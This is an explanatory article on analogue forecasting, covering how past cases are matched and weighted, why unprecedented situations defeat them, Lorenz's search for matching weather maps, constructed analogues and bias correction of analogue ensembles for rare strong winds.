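# When past analogues mislead AI forecasts of unprecedented situations

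## How forecasts from past cases work and what makes a situation new

In analogue forecasting, people predict what will happen in one situation from a past situation that they treat as similar enough, called an *analogue*. An estate agent pricing a house, for example, usually starts with recent sales of houses of about the same size in the same part of town, and expects this one to sell for roughly as much. Meteorologists have searched old weather maps for one that matches today's. Economists estimate what a shock will do to share prices from what earlier shocks did, and some researchers predict the course of a war from earlier wars. Computers now do much of the matching.

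The main alternative to analogue forecasting is the *mechanistic model*, which computes an outcome from its causes, as weather services do when they solve the equations of air flow. Analogue forecasting needs only a record of past cases and some reason to think that similar cases turn out alike. It runs into difficulty when nothing in the record is much like the present, or when a past case looks much like the present but differs in a way that matters.

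### Four parts

Every system of this kind has four parts. The *library* is the record of past situations and what followed them. The *similarity measure* is the rule that scores how alike two situations are. The third part is a rule that picks the analogues, and the fourth is a rule that turns their outcomes into a forecast. The estate agent's library is the list of past sales, her similarity measure combines floor area and location, and she might pick the three closest sales and average their prices.

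Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, use nearly the simplest version of this method. Their past cases come from a long computer simulation of a small system of equations that behaves a little like convecting air. To forecast from a given state, they find the 50 stored states nearest to it, measured by straight-line distance on three quantities. The forecast is what happened next in those 50 cases, with each case weighted equally.

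A more recent example is the *forecasting agent*, a program that gathers evidence on a question and combines it into a probability. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) describes one with an analogue component for economic and financial series. To judge whether a price will be higher in 30 days, the component calculates how often the price rose over 30 days earlier in the same series. That share is a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome in a class of past cases. The component then blends it with a neutral starting value and a small correction for unusually high or low prices. Its similarity measure is crude because every earlier stretch of the right length counts equally. The component uses a series only if it supplies at least 20 comparable outcomes, and otherwise uses a probability that comes with the question.

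Choosing the similarity measure takes most of the judgement. Weather models produce hundreds of variables, but according to *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021), most earlier work matched on only a handful, with weights that individual researchers chose as best they could. Adding variables makes a good match harder to find. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024) explain in *Prediction and Inference* that a good match for the whole atmosphere can take longer to appear than the period any archive covers.

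### The weighted average and its bound

The agent may want her closest matches to count for more. The usual way is to divide the similarity of each case by the sum of all the similarities and use the result as a weight:

forecast = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ, where wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here yᵢ is the outcome of past case i and sᵢ is its similarity to the present one. Nadaraya and Watson proposed this estimator separately in 1964. Picking the 50 nearest cases and weighting them equally is a special form of it, in which the chosen cases have a similarity of 1 and all the others 0. Suppose that the agent has three sales to go on:

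| Past sale | Price in thousands (y) | Similarity (s) | Weight (w) | w × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 100.0 |
| B | 240 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 90.0 |
| C | 300 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 37.5 |
| Total | | 1.6 | 1.000 | 227.5 |

Her forecast is 227,500. Suppose the next house is a mansion worth 900,000, with similarities of only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.07 to the same three sales. The weights become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the forecast is 20,000 + 48,000 + 210,000 = 278,000. Even if all the weight fell on sale C, the forecast would be only 300,000. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the forecast is what *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020) calls a convex combination, which can never fall below the smallest stored outcome or rise above the largest. Dividing the similarities by their total also removes the evidence that all three sales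 are poor matches. This is a serious weakness in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting the solutions to old ones.

Any probability lies between 0 and 1, so for yes-or-no outcomes, which forecasters record as 1 and 0, the bound restricts the forecast only when every stored outcome is the same. If the event happened in none of the stored cases, the plain weighted average gives it a probability of exactly zero.

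Some methods can forecast beyond the bound. *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2020) compares the plain average with a variant that averages the *changes* that followed past cases and adds the result to the present state. If a house last sold for 400,000, and houses like it have since gained 27,500 on average, the variant gives 427,500, which is more than any price in the table. This variant can be badly wrong when it forecasts too far ahead. Another variant fits a straight line through the analogues and extends it. Both replace the bound with an assumption, for instance that expensive houses gain as much as cheap ones. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of AI weather forecasts, makes the general point that skilful extrapolation needs explicit assumptions about how relationships continue past the data.

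### Three kinds of novelty

A situation can be new in more than one way, and the differences decide whether a forecaster gets any warning.

*Beyond the record* means that a familiar quantity takes a value that the library does not contain. For example, the mansion might have 900 square metres of floor when the largest house in the library has 300. This is easy to detect with a similarity measure because even the nearest case is far away, so the system only has to keep that distance and act on it.

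A *new combination* consists of features that are all in the library, but never together or never in this place, such as a six-bedroom house on a street where only one-bedroom flats have sold. Checking each feature separately against its known range will miss it. In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) studied this problem in models that predict where a species could live from the climates where it lives now. For the Australian shrub *Acacia cyclops*, they examined 10,785 points around the world where every climate variable lay within the range of the reference data. At 6,617 of these points (61%), the variables combined in ways that did not fit the pattern of that data. They identified these points with a distance measure that accounts for how variables usually move together. A similarity measure can therefore detect a new combination if it considers the features jointly.

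A situation with a *changed mechanism* looks familiar, but something different now produces the outcome. The house matches the three sales on every feature in the agent's list, but the banks have stopped lending since those sales, and buyers cannot pay what they used to. A similarity measure that compares only those features cannot detect this change.

Platzer and colleagues show this with a formula. To a first approximation, the error of a forecast from a single analogue is

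(difference in mechanism) + (sensitivity) × (distance between the analogue and the present case)

The sensitivity is how strongly a small difference at the start affects the outcome. A bigger library supplies closer analogues, which shrinks the distance term but not the mechanism term. In a simulation, the team made one parameter of the analogues' equations 10% lower than in the true system. The mechanism term was the same for the 10th-nearest and 100th-nearest analogues, while the distance term was much larger for the 100th. Removing the mechanism error takes separate information about how the analogues' mechanism differs from the true system's.

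Detecting a change in the rule that links inputs to outcomes usually requires data on outcomes. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, generated streams of 20,000 cases in which this rule changed halfway through. A detector that used only the inputs missed every change. Oda's own detector, which also uses outcomes, found them all, but only after at least several hundred more cases. In one test, receiving the outcomes 1,000 cases late delayed detection from 1,300 cases after the change to 2,300. These streams were artificial and the changes abrupt, while real changes are rarely so clear-cut. Some changes in the rule also affect the inputs, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts these among the changes that a system can detect without outcomes.

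One kind of novelty can also make another hard to detect. Oda points out that when old and new inputs barely overlap, no data can show whether the mechanism is still the same. A forecaster far beyond the record therefore cannot rule out a changed mechanism.

### Trained networks and implicit look-up

The systems described so far look up past cases, and a user can ask to see the three sales or the 50 nearest states. A neural network doesn't keep its training examples. Instead, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps during training to reduce its error on those examples. Still, there is an argument that a network does something close to look-up.

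Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that the output of any model trained by gradient descent is approximately a starting value plus a sum over the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new case. Two cases count as similar if, over the whole of training, the same changes to the model's parameters would have tended to move its output on both in the same direction. This can differ greatly from ordinary resemblance: in Domingos's example, all the peaks of a sine wave are highly similar, however far apart they are. His theorem is exact only for infinitely small training steps, but Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended it to the training methods used in practice.

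Unlike the estate agent's average, a neural network's forecast can fall outside the range of past outcomes. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) notes that the coefficients in Domingos's sum need not be positive. For example, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on outcomes of 300 and 200 give 350. The theorem also covers every network trained by gradient descent, whether it extrapolates well or badly, so it can't be used to tell which kind a given network is. Guo and colleagues cite experiments in which networks extrapolated perfectly on simple tasks and failed on more complex ones.

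How much a particular model relies on similar past cases therefore has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) tested whether two neural weather models, Aurora and SFNO, replay stored weather. A replayed state should lie much closer to its nearest training example than to the second nearest, but the two distances stayed almost equal over a simulated year. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that AI weather and climate models run too cold for today's climate, as would be expected if they were anchored to training data centred 25 to 30 years earlier. These results can both be true, since a model may drift towards the average climate of its training years without copying any single day. A more direct test is to remove the extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see what it can no longer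 forecast.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced two language models' answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, and the influential documents tended to demonstrate a method instead. The study leaves open whether estimating the chance of a war or a market crash is more like recalling a fact or solving an equation.

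### Scoring a forecast

When analogues end in a yes or a no, the share that ended in yes can be used as the forecast probability. If 14 of 20 similar cases ended in a price rise, the forecast is 14/20, or 70%. *Calibration* is how closely such probabilities match what happens. If 50 forecasts each give a 70% chance, the event should follow in about 35 of them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that it rained only half the time when forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more.

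The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's own version added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

For quantities such as temperature, the usual score is the *root mean square error*, the square root of the average squared error. In a ten-day example on JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the reference site of a World Meteorological Organization working group, the squared errors add up to 100, so the score is √(100/10) ≈ 3.2 °C. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a single day with an error of 6 °C contributes 36 of the 100.

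*Skill* is how much better a forecast does than a simple reference, such as the long-run average. In one of Brier's examples, ten rain forecasts score 0.095 on the modern version of his score. It rained on three of the ten days, and always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21. The skill is 1 − 0.095/0.21 = 0.55, so the forecasts' error was about 55% lower than the reference's. A skill of zero means the forecast did no better than the reference, and a negative skill means it did worse.

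All of these are averages, so a method can score well overall while failing on the new cases. If an event happens once in 100 cases, a forecaster who always answers 0% gets a Brier score of 0.01 without any skill. JWGFVR also warns that pooling unlike cases can mask poor performance in one group of them. A single forecast is even harder to judge, because perfectly calibrated forecasts of 70% still fail three times in ten. One such failure in an unprecedented situation is therefore weak evidence against the method, though a failed forecast of 99% is much stronger evidence.

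## Lorenz's search for two matching weather maps

Edward Lorenz, an MIT meteorologist best known for his work on chaos, searched five years of weather maps for two that matched and reported the results in *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues* (1969). His search is a good test of how close an analogue can get, because the physics of the air was the same in every year. In Platzer and colleagues' formula, the mechanism error was practically zero, and only the distance between the maps mattered.

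Until the First World War, forecasters worked largely from experience and their memory of similar weather patterns, according to *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012). In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that they should solve the equations of air flow instead, and weather services eventually did. Lorenz favoured Richardson's approach, but he wanted analogues to find out how fast a small error in a forecast grows. That growth limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

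Researchers usually measured how fast small errors grow by running a computer model twice from slightly different starting points and watching the two runs drift apart. Results from the models of the 1960s varied widely. Of three that *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) describes, one showed no error growth, one showed errors doubling in ten days, and one showed them doubling in five. Dockery (1972) noted in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, a master's thesis that Lorenz supervised, that such experiments may reveal more about the model than about the real atmosphere.

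Lorenz instead used records of real weather to study how errors grow. If two days in different years had nearly the same weather, he could treat one as the other plus a small error. He could then track the error's growth by comparing the weather that followed each day.

### Five years of maps

Each of Lorenz's maps gave the heights at which the air pressure falls to 850, 500 and 200 millibars (very roughly 1.5, 5.5 and 12 kilometres up) at 1,003 points over the Northern Hemisphere. He had two maps a day for 1963 to 1967, or about 3,650 in all. He measured the similarity of two maps by the root mean square difference in height across the points and levels. He compared only maps from different years whose calendar dates were within a month of each other, since a January map is unlikely to match one from July. This still left more than 400,000 pairs.

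Lorenz found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". Dockery reports that even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as the average pair. From the spread of the differences, Lorenz estimated that he would need 140 years of maps, 28 times the record he had, to find a pair only half as far apart as the average, which would still be a poor match.

The differences between the maps in the closest pairs grew by nearly 10% a day, doubling in about eight days. Lorenz believed that small errors grow faster than this. Errors stop growing when they reach the average difference between two unrelated maps, and their growth is already slowing once they pass half that size. Pairs of mediocre analogues therefore make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

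To correct for this he assumed that an error E grows at the rate

dE/dt = aE − bE²

where a and b are constants. While E is small, the squared term hardly matters and the error grows by a fixed percentage each day. As E approaches the ceiling, the squared term cancels the growth. By working back along this curve from his mediocre pairs, Lorenz estimated that truly small errors double in about 2.5 days. The arithmetic is easy to check. An error that doubles every 2.5 days grows by about 32% a day, and at 70% of the ceiling the formula leaves only 30% of that growth, or a little under 10% a day. This is close to what his best pairs did.

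The figure of 2.5 days therefore depends on an assumed curve, because Lorenz had no small errors to observe. Dockery looked for some in a laboratory model of the atmosphere, a rotating pan of water heated at the rim and cooled at the centre. He turned photographs of the surface into about 100 maps of the flow and compared them in pairs. Rotating the maps against each other created more pairs but no more good matches. The differences between the closest pairs doubled in 6.6 of the pan's "days", from which Lorenz's formula gave 1.7 days for small errors. The gap between 1.7 and 2.5 days was within the statistical uncertainty. Since Dockery used the same formula, his result supports the comparison between pan and atmosphere more than the formula itself.

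Better evidence came from improved computer models. In the mid-1960s a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney settled on a doubling time of five days and concluded from this that detailed forecasts could reach about two weeks ahead. By 1970 the accepted doubling time was about three days, and in the early 1980s a model at the European weather centre ECMWF gave 2.0 to 2.5 days. Lorenz's corrected figure agreed with the later models, but the eight days he had measured directly was at least three times too long.

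### How long a library would have to be

In *Searching for Analogues, How Long Must We Wait?* (1994), Huug van den Dool of the US Climate Prediction Center derived a relationship between the length of the library in years, the distance from a typical map to its nearest match, and the number of *spatial degrees of freedom*, or independent features, in a map. This number is much smaller than the number of grid points because values at neighbouring points tend to rise and fall together. *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999) explains that it also indicates how many weather stations are enough to represent a map.

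Given any two of the library's length, the area's size, and the closeness of the match, the third can be calculated. Van den Dool asked how long a library must be to contain two maps that match over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere to within the observational error of the time. The answer was about 10³⁰ years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

Cecconi and colleagues explain where numbers like this come from. They start by treating a complete description of the weather at one moment as a point in a space with one axis for each variable. As the weather changes, the point moves and over time traces out a region called the *attractor*, which contains all the states the system visits once it has settled into its usual behaviour. The attractor usually has fewer dimensions than the space around it. Its dimension, D, is roughly how many independent numbers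 a forecaster would need to locate the system on it. D need not be a whole number.

Suppose that each variable typically ranges over a distance L, and that a past state counts as a match if it lies within a distance e of the present one. If the attractor is a line, a randomly chosen past state has a chance of about e/L of being a match. On a flat surface it has to be close in two directions at once, so the chance is about (e/L)². In general,

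chance of a match ≈ (e/L)^D

The other step is a result that the Polish mathematician Mark Kac proved, now known as *Kac's lemma*. It states that the average time a system takes to return to a region is one divided by the probability of finding it there. A system that spends 1% of its time in some region must, on average, come back once every 100 steps. Combining the two gives

average wait ≈ (L/e)^D

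A library much shorter than this will probably not contain a match. The table shows the wait for three values of D at Lorenz's rate of two maps a day.

| Dimension D | Match within 1/2 of L | Match within 1/10 of L | Match within 1/100 of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 maps (2 days) | 100 maps (50 days) | 10,000 maps (14 years) |
| 6 | 64 maps (32 days) | 1 million maps (1,400 years) | 10¹² maps (1.4 billion years) |
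| 20 | 1 million maps (1,400 years) | 10²⁰ maps (1.4 × 10¹⁷ years) | 10⁴⁰ maps (1.4 × 10³⁷ years) |

In a system with two dimensions, a few years of maps are enough to find excellent matches, but with 20 dimensions, finding even a very loose match takes longer than any weather service has existed. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because the formula leaves out a multiplying factor that differs between systems.

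Cecconi and colleagues tested the reasoning on two versions of a simplified model of the atmosphere that Lorenz devised in 1996, one with 20 variables and the other with 21. The variables are arranged in a ring, like readings taken around a circle of latitude, and each affects its neighbours. For each version, the researchers chose 1,000 reference states and counted what share of a long simulated record lay within a given distance of them. The share fell as a power of the distance, as the theory predicts. The exponent was about 6.6 with 20 variables and 3.1 with 21.

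This small difference in dimension greatly changed how long a record the search needed. For a match within 1% of the attractor's size, 100 states were enough in the 3.1-dimensional system, while 10 million were still too few in the other. The multiplying factor matters here, because without it the formula would require about 1.6 million states in the 3.1-dimensional system. Oddly, the system with more variables has the lower dimension. This results from the settings the researchers chose, and it means a forecaster cannot judge the difficulty of a search by counting variables.

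Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, measured the waits in an even simpler system, whose attractor has a dimension of about 2.05. The average waits for matches within 20%, 10% and 5% of the observed variable's typical variation were 222, 607 and 1,636 steps. Each halving of the distance multiplied the wait by about 2.7, while the formula predicts a factor of about four. He notes that short records tend to make the growth look slower than it is.

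Enlarging the library helps very little when D is high. By the same formula, the distance to the nearest match shrinks as the library length to the power −1/D, so at 20 dimensions, ten times as much data brings the nearest match only 11% closer. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, use this result against the claim that enough data makes theories unnecessary. They identify two assumptions that such claims usually leave unstated, that similar starting points lead to similar outcomes and that a system will keep behaving as it has. Even where both hold, as they largely do for the weather, the forecaster still has to find a similar starting point.

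A map of the whole hemisphere is nearly always a new combination of weather patterns. Each low over the Atlantic and each ridge over Siberia may closely resemble one in the archive, but almost certainly no single day in the archive matches them all.

### Chaos and the tides

Chaos makes small differences between two weather maps grow until the maps have nothing in common. Cecconi and colleagues argue that this is the main obstacle for forecasters who know the equations, but that the system's dimension matters more for those who have only a record of past weather.

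Once a forecaster finds a good analogue, chaos determines how long the forecast stays useful. If small errors double every 2.5 days, an analogue twice as close extends the useful forecast by 2.5 days. But at 20 dimensions, finding one that close requires a library about a million times as long (2²⁰). The lack of close matches therefore limits analogue forecasting long before chaos does.

Chaos and a scarcity of good matches can also occur without each other. Both of the simulated ring systems are chaotic, yet good matches are common in one and very rare in the other. Cecconi and colleagues describe a chain of oscillators whose frequencies have no common multiple. The chain is not chaotic, so small errors in its starting position do not grow exponentially. But with 20 oscillators its dimension is 20, so searching for a past state that resembles the present one is as hopeless as in the last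 row of the table.

The main success they report is tide prediction. The French mathematician Laplace worked out the equations for tides, but nobody could use them directly to forecast the tide at a port, because they need details of the sea's boundaries that are only partly known and hard to handle numerically. In the first half of the 19th century people were nevertheless compiling good tide tables for any place with a record of past tides. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin, a son of Charles Darwin, later showed that adding together 10 or 20 regular waves predicts the water level well. The frequencies of the waves come from the motions of the Moon, Sun and Earth, and their sizes come from the local record. Kelvin and Darwin built a machine of gears and pulleys to do the sums, and people used machines of this type until digital computers replaced them about a century later.

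The method succeeds even though tides are chaotic too. Studies of tidal records have found that small errors grow almost threefold in about five hours, much faster than in Lorenz's weather maps, but that the effective dimension is only three to four. Smaller waves and eddies add many more dimensions but barely change the water level, so forecasters can ignore them and still find good matches for what ships need to know, and a few hours' warning is often enough.

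Cecconi and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with five large, slow variables, each connected to ten small, fast ones. The dimension of the whole system was about 10 when they looked for matches closer than about the size of the fast variables, but the effective dimension fell to about 3 when they accepted looser matches. Mediocre analogues of the whole system were then good analogues of its slow part, and errors in the slow part also grew more slowly.

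The tide tables are only partly evidence for analogue forecasting. Kelvin and Darwin fitted a formula to the record instead of searching it for a past day like today, and they took the formula's frequencies from the mechanics of the solar system. Knowledge of the causes had already largely reduced the problem to a few numbers, and nobody has a comparably short list for the weather of a whole hemisphere.

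### Matching less of the map

Since the wait depends so strongly on D, the obvious remedy is to match fewer features. Van den Dool's estimate of 10³⁰ years applies to a whole hemisphere, and he made an exception for small areas and for matches on only two or three degrees of freedom. The *Glossary of Meteorology* similarly states that matches as close as observational error are unlikely unless the search is limited to a single variable within about 1,000 kilometres of a point, or to three or fewer degrees of freedom.

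In 1989 van den Dool reported in the *Monthly Weather Review* that short forecasts from analogues over a small area beat *persistence*, the forecast that the weather will stay as it is, and did so by a wider margin at the second forecast step. There were usually several good analogues, and the spread of their outcomes was an excellent guide to how accurate the forecast would be. A single best match cannot give the forecaster this warning of a poor forecast, because it has only one outcome.

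Matching only an area 1,000 kilometres across shortens the useful forecast, because the weather there soon depends on air that was outside the area when the forecaster made the match. Two days with the same pressure pattern over France may have quite different weather over the Atlantic, and that weather reaches France within a day or two. Widening the area to include the Atlantic brings back the dimensions that the smaller area removed.

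Another option is to keep the whole map but match only its leading patterns. Meteorologists use a standard statistical method to break a set of maps into patterns, ranked by how much of the variation each one accounts for. The first two or three may capture much of the behavior of the largest features. Because the remaining patterns are not matched, this approach suits slow, large-scale conditions better than the track of a particular storm.

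Even for slow processes, the record of past cases can be too short. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that comes every few years and lasts for months, and researchers have good records of only a limited number of events. In *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, forecasters at the US agency NOAA described six past cases that resembled conditions in 2014, when they were writing. In one, which began late in 1986, the warming lasted into a second year and grew stronger. The article called it "foolhardy" to predict a two-year event from so few examples, even though two computer models also suggested that one was possible. A very strong El Niño did follow in 2015–16. The 1986 case turned out to be a good guide, but the resemblance alone gave forecasters little reason to pick it over the other five.

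### Building an analogue that never happened

Van den Dool's own solution was to combine many past maps instead of looking for a single match. The forecaster multiplies each past map by a weight, choosing the weights so that the sum, called a *constructed analogue*, comes as close as possible to the present map. The forecast is the sum of what followed each past map, multiplied by the same weights.

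Suppose that the record contains only two past winters. In the first, the western Pacific was 1 °C warmer than normal, the eastern Pacific was normal, and a region of interest was 0.6 °C warmer than normal three months later. In the second, the eastern Pacific was 1 °C warmer than normal, the western Pacific was normal, and the region was later 0.2 °C warmer than normal. This winter the west is 2 °C warmer than normal and the east 1 °C warmer. Doubling the first winter's anomalies and adding the second's matches this winter exactly, though neither past winter is a good match alone. The same weights give a forecast of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.4 °C above normal, which is higher than either past outcome. A weighted average could not exceed the higher outcome, but these weights add up to three rather than one.

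The Climate Prediction Center has used the method to forecast the temperature of the east-central Pacific, the region that forecasters watch for El Niño. In the version that van den Dool describes in *Constructed Analogue Prediction of the East Central Tropical Pacific SST*, the forecaster first reduces the world's sea-surface temperatures to their five leading patterns. IRI's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* adds that the match covers the four consecutive three-month periods before the forecast, so there are 20 numbers to match. A standard regression then finds a weight for each of the 39 years in the library.

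A constructed analogue may never have occurred, whereas in a real one the winds, temperatures and pressures all occurred together and the atmosphere itself produced what followed. The constructed method assumes that effects add up and are proportional to their causes, so that twice the warming has twice the consequence. This is at best an approximation, because features of the weather interact in the equations of air flow, and it gets worse as errors and departures from normal grow. Van den Dool's early evidence for the method was modest. His 1994 paper reports at least one application in which constructed analogues were clearly better than natural ones, but it did not involve forecasting. It estimated surface weather in the United States from the pressure pattern higher up at the same moment.

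Lorenz could tell that his nearest match was poor because it was more than half as far away as the average map. With a constructed analogue, the forecaster loses this warning, because 39 adjustable weights can closely fit 20 numbers for almost any present state, however unusual. The weights can still give some indication that the fit is unreliable. If several are large, or if large positive and negative weights nearly cancel, the method is extrapolating well beyond anything that happened, and the close fit is weak evidence that the forecast will be right.

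Inferring surface weather from the pattern above it is still a practical use of analogues. The *Glossary of Meteorology* mentions it for cases where a numerical model has already computed the state of the atmosphere. The model's equations forecast how the atmosphere changes over time, and the analogues only have to correct or fill in the result at a particular place, where a few variables may be enough for a good match.

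## The analogue ensemble and rare strong winds

The *analogue ensemble* is a method for correcting a physics model's forecast at a particular place. Researchers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) developed it, and Luca Delle Monache and colleagues published it in 2013. Forecasters have since applied it to wind, solar power and electricity demand.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. Weather services usually produce one by running a physics model many times from slightly different starting points, which takes a lot of computing. The analogue ensemble needs only one new run and an archive of the model's past forecasts and the weather that followed them.

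### Matching forecasts instead of maps

To forecast the wind at one site 24 hours ahead, the method works as follows.

1. Run the physics model once. Suppose that it forecasts 8 m/s.
2. Compare this forecast with every stored one that the same model made for the same site and the same lead time, here 24 hours.
3. Keep the most similar past forecasts, for example the closest 11.
4. Look up the winds that instruments measured at the times those 11 forecasts were for. These measurements are the members of the ensemble.

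If three of the 11 measurements are above 10 m/s, the forecast probability of wind above 10 m/s is 3/11, or 27%. Because the members are measurements, they include local effects that the model misses. If the wind at a sheltered site is usually 6 m/s when the model forecasts 8 m/s, most members will be close to 6 m/s.

The usual measure of how far a past forecast A lies from today's forecast F, as set out in *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting*, is

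distance = Σᵢ (wᵢ / σᵢ) × √( Σⱼ (Fᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)² )

Here i runs over the variables, such as wind speed and temperature, and j runs over the hours around the target hour, usually from one hour before to one hour after. Fᵢⱼ and Aᵢⱼ are the values of variable i at hour j in the two forecasts. The weight wᵢ is the importance given to variable i, and σᵢ is that variable's standard deviation in the past forecasts, which puts metres per second and degrees on a common scale.

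Suppose wind speed has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, while temperature has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 8 °C. If the two forecasts differ by 0, 1 and 2 m/s over the three hours, wind contributes (0.7/2) × √5 = 0.78. If they differ by 2 °C in every hour, temperature contributes (0.3/8) × √12 = 0.13. The distance is 0.91, and most of it comes from the wind.

A few variables at one site over three hours have few independent features, so an ordinary archive contains many good matches, whereas Lorenz's archive of hemispheric maps did not. The physics model has already accounted for the rest of the atmosphere.

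*Weather Analogs* tested the method at a site in Pennsylvania, with an archive from 2011 to 2018 and forecasts for 2019. Matching on five weighted variables improved on the physics model, more for sunshine than for wind, although the resulting wind forecasts were on average 0.26 m/s too low. Matching on 227 equally weighted variables instead raised the wind errors to about the level of the physics model's. The analogues also did not help on days when the physics model was already very accurate. The paper cites work by Zhang and colleagues on solar power in south-eastern Massachusetts, in which a blend of analogue forecasts had about 20% less error than the underlying physics models.

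### Why strong winds come out too weak

If the model forecasts 18 m/s, a gale, at a site where it rarely forecasts more than 15, the ensemble is likely to be too weak. In an illustrative ensemble of five, the most similar past forecasts might be 17, 15, 14, 13 and 11 m/s, and the winds that followed them 15, 14, 12, 12 and 10 m/s. The ensemble then averages only 12.6 m/s. Near the top of the range, almost all the closest past forecasts are weaker than the new one, and so are the winds that followed them. For a forecast of 6 m/s, the closest past forecasts lie both just above and just below it, so their differences largely cancel.

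Alessandrini, Delle Monache and Haupt report in *Improving the Analog Ensemble Wind and Solar Power Forecasts for Rare Events* (2018) that the underprediction depends on the gap between today's forecast and the average of the matched past forecasts, which is 18 − 14 = 4 m/s in the example. They found that the error grows as the event becomes rarer. Alessandrini, Simone Sperati and Delle Monache add in *Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* (2019) that the problem is worst when the library is short.

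Counting the good matches explains both effects. If the model forecasts about 18 m/s at a site twice a year, a one-year library has two good matches, and an ensemble of 20 must fill the other 18 places with weaker days. A ten-year library has 20 good matches. An event half as common would need a library twice as long to supply the same number.

The underprediction therefore starts well inside the record. A site may have had winds of 25 m/s before, and the ensemble will still come out too low if such days are scarce. Beyond the record, the bound on weighted averages applies as well, because every member is a past measurement. (Neural weather models have no such strict limit, but they underpredict records too.)

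Smaller ensembles reduce the bias. Keeping only the two closest matches in the example raises the average from 12.6 to 14.5 m/s, but two members provide little information about the range of possible winds.

The bias pulls forecasts towards ordinary values, so they overestimate rare low values. Alessandrini (2023), in *Recent Developments of Machine Learning for Weather Forecasting*, shows this on a map of sunshine over the United States for one moment in July 2018. The analogue ensemble forecast too much sunshine where there was less than 100 watts per square metre, and it produced no values under 50.

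The NCAR researchers found the bias on days when the forecast itself was unusually high. A sound forecast should be right on average on those days, so hindsight does not explain the bias. Selecting only the days that turned out windiest would have made even a sound forecast look too low, because those are the days when the wind exceeded expectations.

### Shifting the members

The researchers' remedy is to add the gap back. In the 2018 version, they raise every member by the difference between today's forecast and the average of the matched past forecasts. Hu and Calovi, in *R/biasCorrection.R*, a program that implements the 2019 method, scale the shift:

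shift = b × (today's forecast − average of the matched past forecasts)

The program finds b by fitting a straight line to pairs of past forecasts and measurements. The slope, b, is the average rise in measured wind when the forecast rises by 1 m/s. It is often below 1 because part of an unusually high forecast tends to be model error. If the user supplies no pairs, the program sets b to 1, which gives the 2018 version. For the forecast of 18 m/s, the shift is 4 m/s when b is 1 and 3.2 m/s when b is 0.8.

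| Matched past forecast (m/s) | Wind measured (m/s) | Corrected, b = 1 | Corrected, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 15 | 19 | 18.2 |
| 15 | 14 | 18 | 17.2 |
| 14 | 12 | 16 | 15.2 |
| 13 | 12 | 16 | 15.2 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 | 13.2 |
| Average: 14 | 12.6 | 16.6 | 15.8 |

The library gives the model's usual error at the site, where the wind was on average 1.4 m/s weaker than forecast. Only the physics model can estimate how much stronger today's wind will be than in the matched cases. Because the correction includes that difference, corrected members can exceed any wind ever measured at the site.

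The 2019 study tested the correction with measurements from more than 500 US stations and found that it significantly reduced the underprediction. For winds above 10 m/s, the correction also improved the *continuous ranked probability score*, which is the Brier score summed over every possible threshold. The study attributes this improvement to better reliability, meaning that the forecast probabilities came closer to how often the winds occurred. The 2018 work reports similar reductions in bias at a wind farm in southern Italy and a solar farm in Kuwait.

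A wind of 10 m/s is a fresh breeze on the Beaufort scale, and many stations measure it regularly, so the improvement above that threshold is good evidence for windy days but weaker evidence for storms of a strength that a station has rarely recorded. *An analog technique to improve storm wind speed prediction* reports that a bias-corrected analogue ensemble combining different physics models had 22% less error than the raw forecasts for the storm Irene and 26% less for Sandy. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the bias correction and how much from the analogues.

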